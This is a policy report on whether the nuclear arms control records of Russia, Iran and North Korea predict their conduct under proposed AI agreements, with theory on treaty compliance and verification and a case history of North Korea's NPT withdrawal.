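# The arms control records of Russia, Iran and North Korea as evidence about future AI agreements

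## The three states, their treaties and the AI agreements now proposed

Arms control consists of agreements between states to limit the weapons they develop, build, keep or use. Most of its modern history concerns nuclear weapons and missiles. Researchers, officials and employees of AI companies now ask whether states could restrain artificial intelligence in a similar way. An immediate objection is that some of the governments that would have to take part, or at least not wreck the attempt, have poor records with the agreements they have already signed.

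People raise this objection about North Korea, Iran and Russia more than about most other governments. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. Iran kept to the limits in its 2015 nuclear deal for about three and a half years, then abandoned them in stages. The United States and its NATO allies say Russia broke one missile treaty. Russia later suspended its participation in another treaty and revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban. American conduct is also part of the record, because the United States withdrew from some of the same agreements, including the Iran deal before Iran began to abandon its limits.

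### The five agreements

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, bars every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China from acquiring nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, checks the other members by accounting for their nuclear material and inspecting their plants, a system called safeguards.

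The 2015 Iran deal (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, or JCPOA) capped Iran's uranium enrichment, its stockpile of enriched uranium and its centrifuges for fixed periods, in return for sanctions relief. The other participants were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. IAEA inspectors checked compliance, with more access than ordinary safeguards gave them.

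The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side inspected the other's sites until 2001, then relied on its own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means.

New START, which the same two countries signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. The two sides inspected each other's bases up to 18 times a year and exchanged data on their forces. The treaty expired in February 2026.

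The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion. It has never entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and several, including the United States, have not. Even so, a commission in Vienna runs a worldwide network of seismic and other stations to detect tests.

All five therefore included some verification, meaning a way for one party to check that another is keeping the agreement, though its strength varied a good deal. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot see inside buildings, which is one reason the more demanding agreements added inspectors. Even with inspectors, time passes between the start of a violation and its discovery by another party. If this detection lag is longer than a cheat needs to get what it wants, the agreement is worth much less. Most agreements also offer inducements, or benefits for joining or complying,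 such as sanctions relief in the JCPOA and help with civilian nuclear power in the NPT.

### Leaving, suspending and breaking

People often lump the cases together as "breaking treaties", but in law the three governments did quite different things.

Withdrawal means leaving a treaty under its own exit clause. The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea invoked this clause, though other governments still dispute whether it gave proper notice. The INF Treaty had a similar clause with six months' notice, which the United States used in 2019.

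A state that suspends a treaty stops carrying out its duties but formally remains a party. Russia suspended New START in February 2023. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid.

Revoking ratification is unusual. Governments generally sign a treaty first and ratify it later, and only ratification fully commits them. Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in 2000, then revoked its ratification in 2023 but kept its signature. This put it in the same legal position as the United States, which signed the treaty but never ratified it.

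A violation is a forbidden act by a state that still belongs to the agreement. For example, the United States accused Russia of developing and deploying a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty while still a member. Russia denied this and made counter-accusations.

Iran's case fits none of these neatly. The JCPOA was a political deal, not a ratified treaty. The United States left it in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later, citing paragraphs that it read as letting it cut back its commitments if others failed to meet theirs. Britain, France and Germany rejected that reading.

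These distinctions matter when drafting an AI agreement. When a state withdraws from a treaty or suspends its participation, it does so publicly, and the other parties can respond. They cannot respond to a secret violation until verification detects it.

### The word "revisionist"

A revisionist state is one that others judge to want to change the existing international order, as opposed to a status quo state. Scholars of international relations had used both terms for decades before the US National Security Strategy of December 2017 called China and Russia "revisionist powers" and put Iran and North Korea in a separate class of "rogue" states. Later commentary has tended to merge the two groups. This report uses "revisionist states" to mean Russia, Iran and North Korea. It leaves out China, mainly because China is a leading AI power and already in direct talks with Washington.

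None of the three accepts the description. Russian officials say that they defend the order laid down in the UN Charter and that the United States is rewriting it, citing the American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iran usually replies by citing the American exit from the JCPOA, and North Korea describes its arsenal as a defence against American hostility. The counter-charge has some merit. In November 2026, Trump joined Xi and Putin in issuing a declaration in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) quotes the analyst Jonathan Eyal, who found the declaration's most interesting aspect to be "the pushback against international norms and courts".

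The label is useful shorthand but poor evidence of whether a government will keep an agreement. It reflects a judgement about what the government wants, and a government that dislikes the international order can still keep a particular agreement that suits it.

### Three kinds of AI agreement

An AI agreement, broadly defined, is any agreement between states that restricts the development, supply or use of AI. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* sorts older arms control agreements by the stage at which they apply. Some are meant to deny states the underlying technology, others ban or limit production, and others only regulate use in war. Proposals for AI divide along similar lines and would place very different demands on Russia, Iran and North Korea.

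A development limit would cap or pause the training of the most capable models. Training takes a great deal of computing power (compute), mostly from specialised chips in data centres, so compute is the obvious thing to count. Several groups have published draft treaties of this type. A development limit would require a state to refrain from something, much as New START required Russia to keep its deployed strategic warheads under a set number. A secret violation would do more damage under this type of agreement than under the other types proposed.

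Under a supply control, states that produce chips, models or know-how agree to keep them from certain other states. The revisionist state is the target and does not have to sign, so its record of keeping promises matters less than its record of evading embargoes. But a state can be both a target of controls and a possible party to an agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024). In O'Keefe's scheme, participating states regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict non-participants' access to essential inputs. Iran, for example, would have to choose between joining and going without, so access to the technology would be an inducement to join.

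Whether denial can work at all is disputed. Lamberth and Scharre think an attempt to "bottle up" AI is unlikely to succeed because it is a general-purpose technology that spreads through civilian industry. Advocates of supply control reply that the software may spread, but the advanced chips come through a narrow supply chain, and controls should focus there. Hatz reports a further, political objection that a club of technologically advanced states would deepen the division between those who have the technology and those who do not. Critics make the same complaint about the nuclear regime.

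A rule on use restricts what states do with a technology, not the technology itself. The usual example is a rule that humans, not AI systems, must decide on any launch of nuclear weapons. Such a rule is the easiest kind to join because a state only has to make a promise. It is probably also the hardest to check, since a command post where a human makes the decision looks much like one where no human does. The historical evidence is only partly encouraging. Lamberth and Scharre find that states at war have kept complete bans on a weapon better than rules that allow it in some circumstances. They also count the ban on blinding lasers as a success so far, and that ban defines the prohibited weapons by their purpose rather than by a technical threshold.

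### AI diplomacy in late 2026

The most active talks are between the United States and China. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but the meeting produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Two months later in Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times.

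The only guardrail with any content is a rule on use, and the account of it comes from the American side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a television interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said at one point that humans were to take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that no "major military operation" was to start without a human. The second version would allow much that the first forbids, such as a drone choosing its own targets once a battle is under way. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. It is not wholly new, since Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

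Putin was also in Shenzhen, but the three-way declaration does not cover AI. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, summarizes it as covering UN reform, fuel supplies, the reach of international courts and avoiding nuclear war.

Supply controls so far are mostly national policy. AsiaOne reported that, in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power.

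Two other documents come up often in this debate, and neither is an agreement between states. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies (the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general). Reuters reported in December that six American companies had agreed under it to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026 that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter points towards a limit on development, but it is a request to one government.

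Russia's conduct in multilateral forums is the most direct evidence available of how one of the three states behaves when other governments propose rules for AI. The clearest example comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that produced the blinding-laser ban. Its members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to open negotiations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little or no human control. Løvold (2026) describes the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By two o'clock on Saturday morning, the majority had fallen back on a text that left open whether the result would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions",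 and both were removed. The members decided only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Because the convention works by consensus, any member can veto the next step too.

Løvold campaigns for a treaty and so is not neutral, but other reports agree about Russia. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) named it among the states delaying the talks, and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, wrote that 128 countries would go on talking until 2028 because Russia had blocked formal negotiations. Løvold adds that the United States helped to weaken the text throughout and got the outcome it wanted. Because Washington was pushing in the same direction as Russia, the Geneva talks are not clear evidence that revisionist states in particular will not accept rules on AI.

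Russia also proposes AI measures of its own. In late November a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and Western countries were among those opposed, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December, though such resolutions are not binding. The draft says that AI must not become the privilege of a few states or companies and calls for wider access for developing countries. It expressly excludes military uses, according to another Sputnik report, *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026). In the same month as the committee vote, Russia proposed international liability for the criminal use of AI, according to Antipov's *Нейросети и игровые чаты под прицелом ООН* (2026). These positions are fairly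 consistent in favouring access to AI and rules against criminals while resisting binding rules on what Russia's own armed forces may do. A supply control would conflict directly with Russia's support for wider access.

Russia and Iran have also joined the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-backed intergovernmental body. Russia was among the 29 states that signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Iran's ambassador signed on 31 July, and *Iran joins founding states of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV, counts Iran as a founding member. Xinhua's *29 стран подписали соглашение об учреждении Всемирной организации сотрудничества* (2026) summarises the organisation's purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance so that AI develops safely and fairly, and its summary mentions no caps or inspections. Joining shows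 that the two governments will enter AI institutions on friendly terms, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept a limit. Xinhua names only a few of the signatories, and North Korea is not among those named.

As of early December 2026, Russia, Iran and North Korea are not party to any binding, verified limit on AI, and apparently no other state is either. No government has yet had the chance to keep or break such an agreement, so people use the nuclear record to judge what kind of AI agreement, if any, these three governments would join, whether they would comply with it, and whether anyone could detect a violation in time.

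## Theory: what a state's treaty record can reveal

A government that broke its last agreement seems likely to break its next one. How far that holds depends on why governments keep agreements, and scholars disagree about that.

### One reputation or several

No court or police force can make a powerful state keep a treaty, so many theorists explain compliance by reputation. A state that breaks an agreement looks unreliable, which makes other states less willing to deal with it, and most states comply because they fear losing those future deals. In the simplest version of the theory, each state has a single reputation, so breaking a fisheries treaty also makes other states trust it less on trade and missiles.

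Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that a state can have different reputations for different agreements. It often keeps some much better than others, and its partners would be foolish to ignore the difference. In their account, the cost of complying with a treaty changes with events such as a recession, and a state defects when that cost exceeds what the treaty is worth to it. A violation therefore gives other states reason to doubt the violator only over agreements whose costs depend on similar events and which it values no more than the one it broke. Downs and Jones compare this to hiring a teenage neighbour. If he botched your website, you would not ask him to teach programming, but you might still trust him to mind the house if he had always done such jobs well.

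Downs and Jones think sanctions are generally attempts at coercion rather than proof that a violation has ruined a state's reputation in general. States that impose sanctions cut cooperation where the loss hurts the violator most. If they had stopped trusting the violator altogether, they would instead cut cooperation wherever its next breach could hurt them most. By this test, the oil and banking sanctions on Iran are poor evidence that other governments expect Iran to break every kind of agreement.

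Brewster (2009) raises a different difficulty in *The limits of reputation on compliance*. The reputation belongs to the state, but governments make the decisions. A government may leave office before the state suffers the consequences of a violation. A dictator with secure support at home may expect to rule indefinitely and so care about the state's reputation, while one who faces a revolt may care very little about the years ahead. If foreign governments expect a new leadership to behave differently, they will partly forgive it for the old one's conduct. If they attribute the violation to how the state is organised, the bad reputation lasts, but no leader can do much to improve it, so it gives leaders little reason to comply.

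This is little comfort in Russia's case, because Vladimir Putin has been president or prime minister since 1999, and other governments would have to negotiate with the man responsible for the record. The United States, by contrast, agreed the Iran deal under one president and left it under another. On Brewster's reasoning, a new administration can escape some of the blame for an old one's breach, but foreign governments will also put less trust in promises meant to outlast the president who made them. However, the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues in a recent book that uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can make agreements between adversaries possible, according to the summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

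The legal scholar Andrew Guzman has proposed a compromise between a state having one reputation and having many, in which the damage from a violation spreads like ripples on a lake and weakens with distance. Nobody has a way to measure this effect. In *Unpacking the State's Reputation*, Brewster (2009) complains that scholars use reputation as an error term that makes their claims "invariably correct", because they can call the potential damage to a state's reputation large when it complies and small when it does not.

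### What a record can hide

A state may have a clean record only because its treaties required little. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states mostly keep their regulatory treaties with little enforcement. But governments choose which treaties to join and how strict to make them, and they often promise little more than they would have done anyway. Compliance with such treaties is no evidence of how the same governments would behave under a demanding one. To judge Russia's record under New START, for example, one would need to know how many warheads Russia would have deployed without the treaty.

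The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, ridicules the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. The INF Treaty is evidence against this view, because Moscow destroyed a whole class of missiles under it. A sceptic could answer that Mikhail Gorbachev's government cannot have considered those missiles critical, but this would need evidence other than the decision to give them up. Otherwise, the claim would fit any outcome.

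Bad records can also mislead. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states very often fall short of a treaty without having decided to cheat. The treaty's language may be ambiguous, the state may lack the capacity to do what it promised, or social and economic conditions may change unexpectedly. This view, known as the management school, holds that clearer rules and practical help usually do more good than punishment, and that a treaty can work well enough with imperfect compliance.

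Downs and colleagues object that the management school bases its conclusion on undemanding treaties, which need little enforcement because states gain little by breaking them. Downs and Jones add that governments have some control over all three causes of noncompliance, so a state can excuse a violation by citing confusion or incapacity that it could have avoided.

The management view fits some nuclear disputes better than others. Iran and the European governments read certain paragraphs of the JCPOA differently, and clearer drafting might have helped. If the American account of Russia's cruise missile is right, unclear drafting explains little of that violation, since a state does not develop and deploy a banned missile by accident.

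### When complying pays

Another approach is to set reputation aside and look at what a violator gains before the other side responds. Lamberth and Scharre think fear of a response in kind does more than a treaty's legal status to make states comply. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

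The following example and its numbers are invented. A state receives a payoff of 3 in each period it complies with an agreement and 5 in each period it cheats undetected. Detection takes d periods, after which punishment reduces the state's payoff to 1 in every later period. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the government gives to the next period relative to the present one.

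Complying for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 5 for d periods and 1 from then on, which comes to (5 − 4δ^d)/(1 − δ). Complying is therefore the better choice, or at least as good, when

δ^d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

To deter cheating, inspectors must detect it within 6 periods if the discount factor δ is 0.9, and within 3 if δ is 0.8. A government that fears for its survival, like Brewster's dictator facing a revolt, has a low δ because it gives less weight to the future, so inspectors have to detect its cheating sooner.

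Suppose the state expects the other side to default in one period out of four, for instance by withholding promised sanctions relief. Complying yields 1 instead of 3 when the other side defaults, so it yields 2.5 on average, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

| Chance of default in each period | Average value of complying | Detection needed within (δ = 0.9) | Detection needed within (δ = 0.8) |
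|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 periods | 3 periods |
| 1 in 4 | 2.5 | 4 periods | 2 periods |
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 2 periods | 1 period |

The table assumes that the default does not harm a state that cheats, because that state is already building the forbidden capability. If, until it is caught, a cheating state loses as much from the default as a complying state does, the middle figure for δ = 0.9 is 5 periods instead of 4, which is still stricter than 6. If default is certain, complying leaves a state no better off than being punished, so no inspection system is quick enough to make compliance worthwhile.

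A violation is thus stronger evidence against a state if its partner was keeping the bargain at the time. A state that starts to exceed its limits after its partner stops providing the promised benefits might have complied indefinitely with a reliable partner.

The example also assumes that detection ends the cheat's advantage, which may be false for AI. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a system that discovers a forbidden training run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information, not a warning. Suppose the cheat keeps enough of the benefit to get 3 after detection instead of 1. Cheating then always yields more than complying, however short the detection lag. The same is true if violations are never punished, and the National Institute for Public Policy claims that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect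 the arms control process.

### Inspectors and targets

The risk of default is part of what theorists call the commitment problem. A state that gives up a weapon loses some bargaining power. The other side may then withhold the agreed benefits or attack, and no promise made today can rule that out. Meanwhile, the other side worries that the disarmed state will secretly rearm. The two sides may therefore fail to reach a deal even if both prefer one to an arms race.

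Inspection looks like a solution to half of this. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, because a state could simply let the other side look. With enough monitoring, they write, "it does not matter whether either side has revisionist interests". In their model, a deal without inspectors can hold only if

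δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k

The left side is what a cheat stands to lose. S is the total gain from having a deal instead of an arms race or a war. The bracketed expression is the chance that the other side finds out during a period of cheating, either because the weapon works and becomes known (probability λ) or because intelligence catches an attempt that has not yet worked (probability τ). The right side is the temptation to cheat. W is what the state can expect once it has the weapon, P is what it can expect if the deal collapses, and k is the cost of trying. A state that can arm quickly, or that would gain a great deal by arming, needs closer monitoring. A cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because cheating on a cap shifts the balance of power less.

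Inspectors raise τ, but they may also learn things useful in a war. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Inspectors need enough access to deter cheating, but the access must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. When no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides keep arming, even though this leaves both worse off.

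Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. At the time, the United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam's officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it looks. The same caution applies to Iran, whose government complains that inspection data helped its attackers.

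Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but did not agree to limit aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed its low stocks of war material.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off. In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round it proposed intrusive inspections at a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence, and they accepted on-site inspection.

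Coe and Vaynman chose these cases for their variety, not at random. The cases are good evidence that the trade-off can prevent an agreement, and weaker evidence of how often it does.

### Civilian and military uses

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies. It classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the two versions look alike, checking a limit takes intrusive inspection. If the technology is everywhere, inspectors will see much that is unrelated to the agreement.

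Nuclear technology has only the first of these problems. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants are few, expensive and mostly separate from everything else, so inspectors learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why so many states could accept IAEA safeguards.

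Technologies with both problems fall into what they call a "dead zone", where they place cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and, since about 1970, space technology. They find almost no arms control agreements on these technologies. The exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

The best evidence that technology matters separately from trust comes from the late 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces, in June 1979. In that period, with the same reputations, they failed to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons. One obstacle was that a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet side kept asking for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle.

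Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail for the same reasons. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI from the outside, and armed forces and companies will use AI for so many things that neither will want to show inspectors how it works. AI was not among their 24 technologies, so this is an extrapolation, and it applies better to some AI agreements than to others. For example, if a development limit covered every training run above a certain size, inspectors would not need to tell a military model from a civilian one. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s and 1930s, a ban on making any mechanised vehicles. It would have been easier to check, but it would have deprived the civilian economy of those vehicles.

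Even under a blanket limit, inspections could expose secrets. Daley observes that a large training cluster is a visible industrial installation that needs a lot of power and cooling, but it may also serve intelligence agencies and commercial customers. A monitor who examined its workload closely enough to confirm compliance could learn about all of these users. Better AI analysis may even make agreement harder, because a state must consider what an adversary could later use it to infer from data that looks harmless today.

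Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities, so that other states can judge compliance by what a government does. They admit that other states would then respond only after the damage. That might be tolerable for a rule against AI-assisted attacks on power grids, but it would be too late for a rule on who decides to launch nuclear weapons.

### Carrying the nuclear record over to AI

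If states have a single reputation, the nuclear record counts against Russia, Iran and North Korea in any AI negotiation. Under the separate-reputations theory, the record's relevance depends on the agreement. Downs and Jones think security agreements probably have unusually wide effects, because a major shock to security also disturbs agreements in other fields. A limit on AI development would in effect be a security agreement, and the same worsening of relations with Washington that made nuclear limits burdensome would make it burdensome too, so the record should carry over strongly. It should carry over much less to an agreement such as a convention on the criminal use of AI. If an AI agreement offered Iran far more than the JCPOA did, Iran's conduct under the JCPOA would also be a poorer guide to whether it would comply.

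Brewster's argument implies that a state's record should count for much less as evidence after a real change of government, and that a bad record is a weak reason to exclude a state from a limit on AI development. She makes the second point about the NPT, where excluding violators defeats the purpose because the treaty needs wide membership. Likewise, excluding North Korea from a cap on AI training would leave its training uncapped.

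According to the selection argument, a state with no prospect of training a frontier model could keep a development limit perfectly for years, and its compliance would reveal almost nothing about what it would do once it had the chips. Management-school scholars would expect honest disputes from the start. Lamberth and Scharre note that even the definition of AI is open to interpretation, and more efficient algorithms could make an agreed limit on compute obsolete within a few years.

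On the theories of commitment and transparency, the terms of the agreement matter more than the character of the state. On the commitment view, it matters whether the United States and its partners would still deliver the promised benefits after several elections. On the transparency view, a state's past acceptance of inspectors may be too optimistic a guide to whether it would accept them under an AI agreement. Russia admitted American inspectors to its nuclear bases under New START to count missiles and warheads. Inspectors in a data centre might have to examine the work being done there, and Russia could refuse them even if it meant to keep the agreement.

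## Case history: North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and it went on to build nuclear weapons. Before leaving, it froze plutonium production for eight years with inspectors on site.

### Accession and the first notice to withdraw

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, largely because the Soviet Union had offered to build it nuclear power stations if it did. The Soviet Union never built them. A new member has 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but North Korea took more than six years. During the delay it objected to the American nuclear weapons in South Korea, which President George H. W. Bush ordered withdrawn in late 1991. Meanwhile, North Korea was running a small reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre, and building a plant to separate plutonium from its spent fuel.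 Inspectors did not see either facility until 1992.

Inspectors found a problem within about two months of starting work. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and that the amount was small, about 90 grams. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the process, and by July 1992 they could see that the two did not match each other or the stated history of the fuel.

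One of the methods estimates when plutonium was separated. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 at a known rate, and separation removes the americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly how long ago the separation took place. The results indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and therefore had plutonium it had not declared. The IAEA could not say whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms.

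More waste samples might have settled the dispute over North Korea's plutonium. The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures of a type used to store nuclear waste, and a history on a United Nations website says the North Koreans had planted trees to disguise them. IAEA officials briefly visited one in September 1992 and saw a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it had another level below ground. Pyongyang refused further access because the sites were military and because the IAEA was using a third party's intelligence.

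On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, formally requested a special inspection, which can go beyond the places covered by ordinary inspections. North Korea refused. On 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT, complaining of a large American–South Korean military exercise and of bias at the IAEA. Its government said that accepting the inspection would "legitimize the espionage acts by the United States".

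This is the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, and North Korea's fear may have been sincere. But Blix offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets as long as inspectors could still take samples, and North Korea refused this too. It had good reason to avoid more sampling, because the first samples had shown that its declaration was false.

The IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the UN Security Council. The United States then agreed to high-level talks, and on 11 June North Korea suspended its withdrawal. The anti-nuclear group WISE International noted at the time that this was one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. Western governments concluded that North Korea was still a party to the treaty and bound by all its obligations. North Korea maintained that it had left and had only suspended the effect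 of its withdrawal during the talks.

### The Agreed Framework as an exchange

In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon without letting the IAEA take the measurements that would have revealed the reactor's operating history. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and on 21 October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework.

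North Korea froze five facilities: the working reactor, the separation plant, a fuel factory and two much larger reactors still under construction. American officials thought these two could have produced enough plutonium for about 30 bombs a year. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon continuously from November 1994 to December 2002, according to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024). The spent fuel rods were sealed in canisters but stayed in the country.

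North Korea also agreed to remain in the NPT and to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea, according to a summary by NTI, an American non-profit. The declaration, reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, bans enrichment and separation plants as well as nuclear weapons. But North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until a significant part of the promised reactor project was complete, which in effect put off the question of the missing plutonium for years.

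In return, the United States agreed to arrange two light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts by a target date of 2003, according to the text in "The World and Japan" Database (1994). Light-water reactors have to shut down for refuelling, so inspectors can more easily notice anyone removing fuel, and the plutonium they produce is much less useful for bombs, as the Federation of American Scientists (1996) explained. Until the first reactor was ready, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year under the *Agreed Framework*. A consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), was to supply the reactors and the oil. South Korea would pay for most of the construction, with Japanese help.

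| Undertaking | Position in autumn 2002 |
|---|---|
| North Korea: freeze five plutonium facilities | The freeze was holding, with inspectors present |
| North Korea: leave the 8,000 spent rods unprocessed | The rods were still under seal |
| North Korea: implement the 1992 declaration, including its ban on enrichment | North Korea was secretly working on enrichment |
| North Korea: comply fully with safeguards | Not yet due, because the reactor project was late |
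| United States: arrange two reactors by 2003 | Builders had just poured the first concrete |
| United States: supply 500,000 tons of oil a year | Oil was arriving, after repeated delays |
| Both: move towards normal relations | Washington had eased some sanctions, but neither side had opened an office in the other's capital |

The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* explains that the deal was an executive agreement, so the Senate did not vote on it. Congress still had to provide money, and in November 1994 Republicans, many of them hostile to the deal, won control of both houses.

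By 1998 a U.S. Senate subcommittee was asking why KEDO was $47 million in debt and behind on its oil deliveries, and why North Korea was accusing Washington of failing to honour its core commitments. In June 2002 the Congressional Research Service (2002) called the pace of implementation "very slow". Even so, *U.S. Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin 2005) put American aid since 1995 at over $1 billion, about 40 per cent of it energy assistance through KEDO.

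### Enrichment and the withdrawal of 2003

In October 2002 the American diplomat James Kelly told North Korean officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew of a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb besides plutonium. The Americans believed the officials had admitted to the programme. North Korea later denied making any admission and said it had only claimed a right to nuclear weapons.

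The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment, so North Korea could argue that the freeze itself was intact. That argument is weak, because the deal incorporated the 1992 declaration, and the NPT requires a member to place all its nuclear material under safeguards. It was much less certain how far the enrichment programme had advanced, and American intelligence agencies lowered their confidence in parts of their assessment in 2007. In November 2010 North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon that his hosts said contained 2,000 working centrifuges.

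How long it took to detect North Korea's cheating depends on what counts as detection. The Wikipedia entry *Agreed Framework* quotes Joel Wit, who coordinated the deal at the State Department, as saying that American officials knew of the enrichment cheating from 1998. The United States confronted North Korea about four years later, and an outsider first saw centrifuges eight years after that.

The exchange collapsed after Kelly's visit. In November 2002 KEDO, under American pressure, decided to stop the oil shipments. In December North Korea ended the freeze, removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day.

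Article X of the treaty requires a departing member to give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and to state its reasons, which must be extraordinary events related to the subject matter of the treaty. North Korea's government argued that it had served all but one day of the notice period in 1993 and so owed only one more day. The treaty has no provision for suspending a notice period. Many governments and lawyers held that the suspension had cancelled the first notice and that North Korea needed to give a new one. Even on that view, the new period would have ended in April 2003.

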